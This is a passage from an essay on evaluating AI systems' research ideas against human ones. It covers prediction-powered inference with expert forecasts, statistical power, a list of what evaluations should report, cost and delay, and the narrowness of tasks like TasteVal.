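| 0.2 | 4% | 3% | 41 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 13% | 46 |
| 0.58 | 34% | 27% | 55 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 39% | 66 |

At a correlation of 0.2, judging 200 ideas is worth about one extra experiment. Even that small gain may disappear, because the organisers must estimate λ from the same 40 results, which by a rough calculation adds about 2% to the variance. At 0.7, the judgments are worth 26 extra experiments. Expert opinion can therefore save a lot of experimental work only where it predicts results well, and the organisers find out whether it does by carrying out ideas.

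Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the ideas carried out must be a random draw, or the forecast errors in the sample won't represent the errors in the rest. The forecasts must also come from people or models that haven't learnt from these results. If an organiser trains a model on the 40 outcomes and then uses its predictions for the same 40, a mistake known as double-dipping, the margin of error will be too small. The original method fixes λ, the weight given to the forecasts, at 1, so poor forecasts can make the estimate less precise than ignoring them would. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data instead, and its theory and experiments suggest that this is "essentially never worse" than using the results alone.

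Even after the adjustment, 40 experiments leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of the 14-point gap is also about 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 14 points in the AI system's favour to 42 in the researchers'. Measuring how far each method beat the baseline, instead of only whether it did, would help. The sample would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between the sources. It would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43 between forecasts and results, so it could show that the judges forecast very well but could easily miss modest skill.

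### What to report

Readers can't tell a careful evaluation from a careless one if the paper gives only a win rate. They also need to know:

- how many ideas each source produced, how many the organisers discarded, and who or what chose the rest
- how often judges guessed the source correctly, separately for AI and human texts
- how far judges agreed before any discussion or filtering, how far they agreed afterwards, and what share of the judgments the filters removed
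- the result with ideas, not reviews, as the unit of analysis, along with the number of judges
- the variance due to ideas, judges and noise, including how much judges changed their minds about the control ideas
- the Brier score of the forecasts beside that of the plain success rate
- how many projects nobody finished, and what changed in those that somebody did

The published data should include the individual scores. Several of the problems in earlier studies were discovered only because the studies included enough detail for others to recalculate the results.

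### Cost, delay and narrowness

The most obvious objection is the cost. Si and colleagues paid the people who carried out ideas $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and paid reviewers $50 a review. That comes to about $2,850 per project, before computing costs. At those rates, the 40 experiments in the example would cost about $114,000 and the 600 initial reviews another $30,000. Most academic groups can't afford that for one evaluation. A company that wants to claim its system does better science than people can easily afford it, so it has less excuse for stopping at a preference survey.

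AI agents can carry out some ideas for much less money. In Kanke's study, proposing, coding and running five small experiments cost $15 to $24 on average, and the median experiment took 12 minutes to code and run. But the results then depend partly on the agent's coding skill. TasteVal limits this problem by having the same agent write the code for every participant. The agent isn't told whether the instructions come from a person or a model. This keeps the comparison fair, although ideas that the agent can't code will still look bad.

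Delay is harder to avoid, because three months of work plus reviewing can outlast the period in which anyone cares about the model tested. But the evaluation also measures how well the judges predict results, and judges change more slowly than models. If specialists' forecasts in a field have a correlation of 0.5 with results, the next system's developers can rely on those specialists somewhat more. They would still need to carry out a few of the new system's ideas, because those ideas may mislead the same judges in new ways.

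The strongest objection is that the evaluation is too narrow. Any limit on time and money favours ideas that produce results quickly, so a system with excellent judgment about ten-year problems could score badly. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the TasteVal tasks to be easy to verify and quick to give feedback, and the tasks test only how well someone designs experiments for a given problem. Choosing the problem is arguably the more important part of research taste. An evaluation like the one above can include that choice, but only among problems small enough for a three-month project. The organisers can limit their claim to projects of that size and follow a few larger ideas for longer, but adding more ideas won't make the evaluation less narrow.

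Organisers with less money can stop earlier and claim less.

| What they do | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| Blinded ratings, with fair selection, source guesses and overlapping judges | Experts like these prefer one source's written ideas, by a stated amount |
| The same, plus forecasts of finished but unpublished experiments | How well these judges forecast ordinary research in the field |
| The same, plus ten of the new ideas, drawn at random and carried out | Whether the judges are badly wrong about the new ideas on average |
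| The full version | Whether there is a large difference between the sources, and whether the judgments predict results well |

Even ten experiments can be enough to detect overconfidence in the judges. If they give every idea a 60% chance and only two of the ten succeed, there was about a 1% chance of so few successes had their forecast been right. But if all ten ideas come from the AI system, the organisers still won't know whether the judges would have been just as wrong about human ideas.
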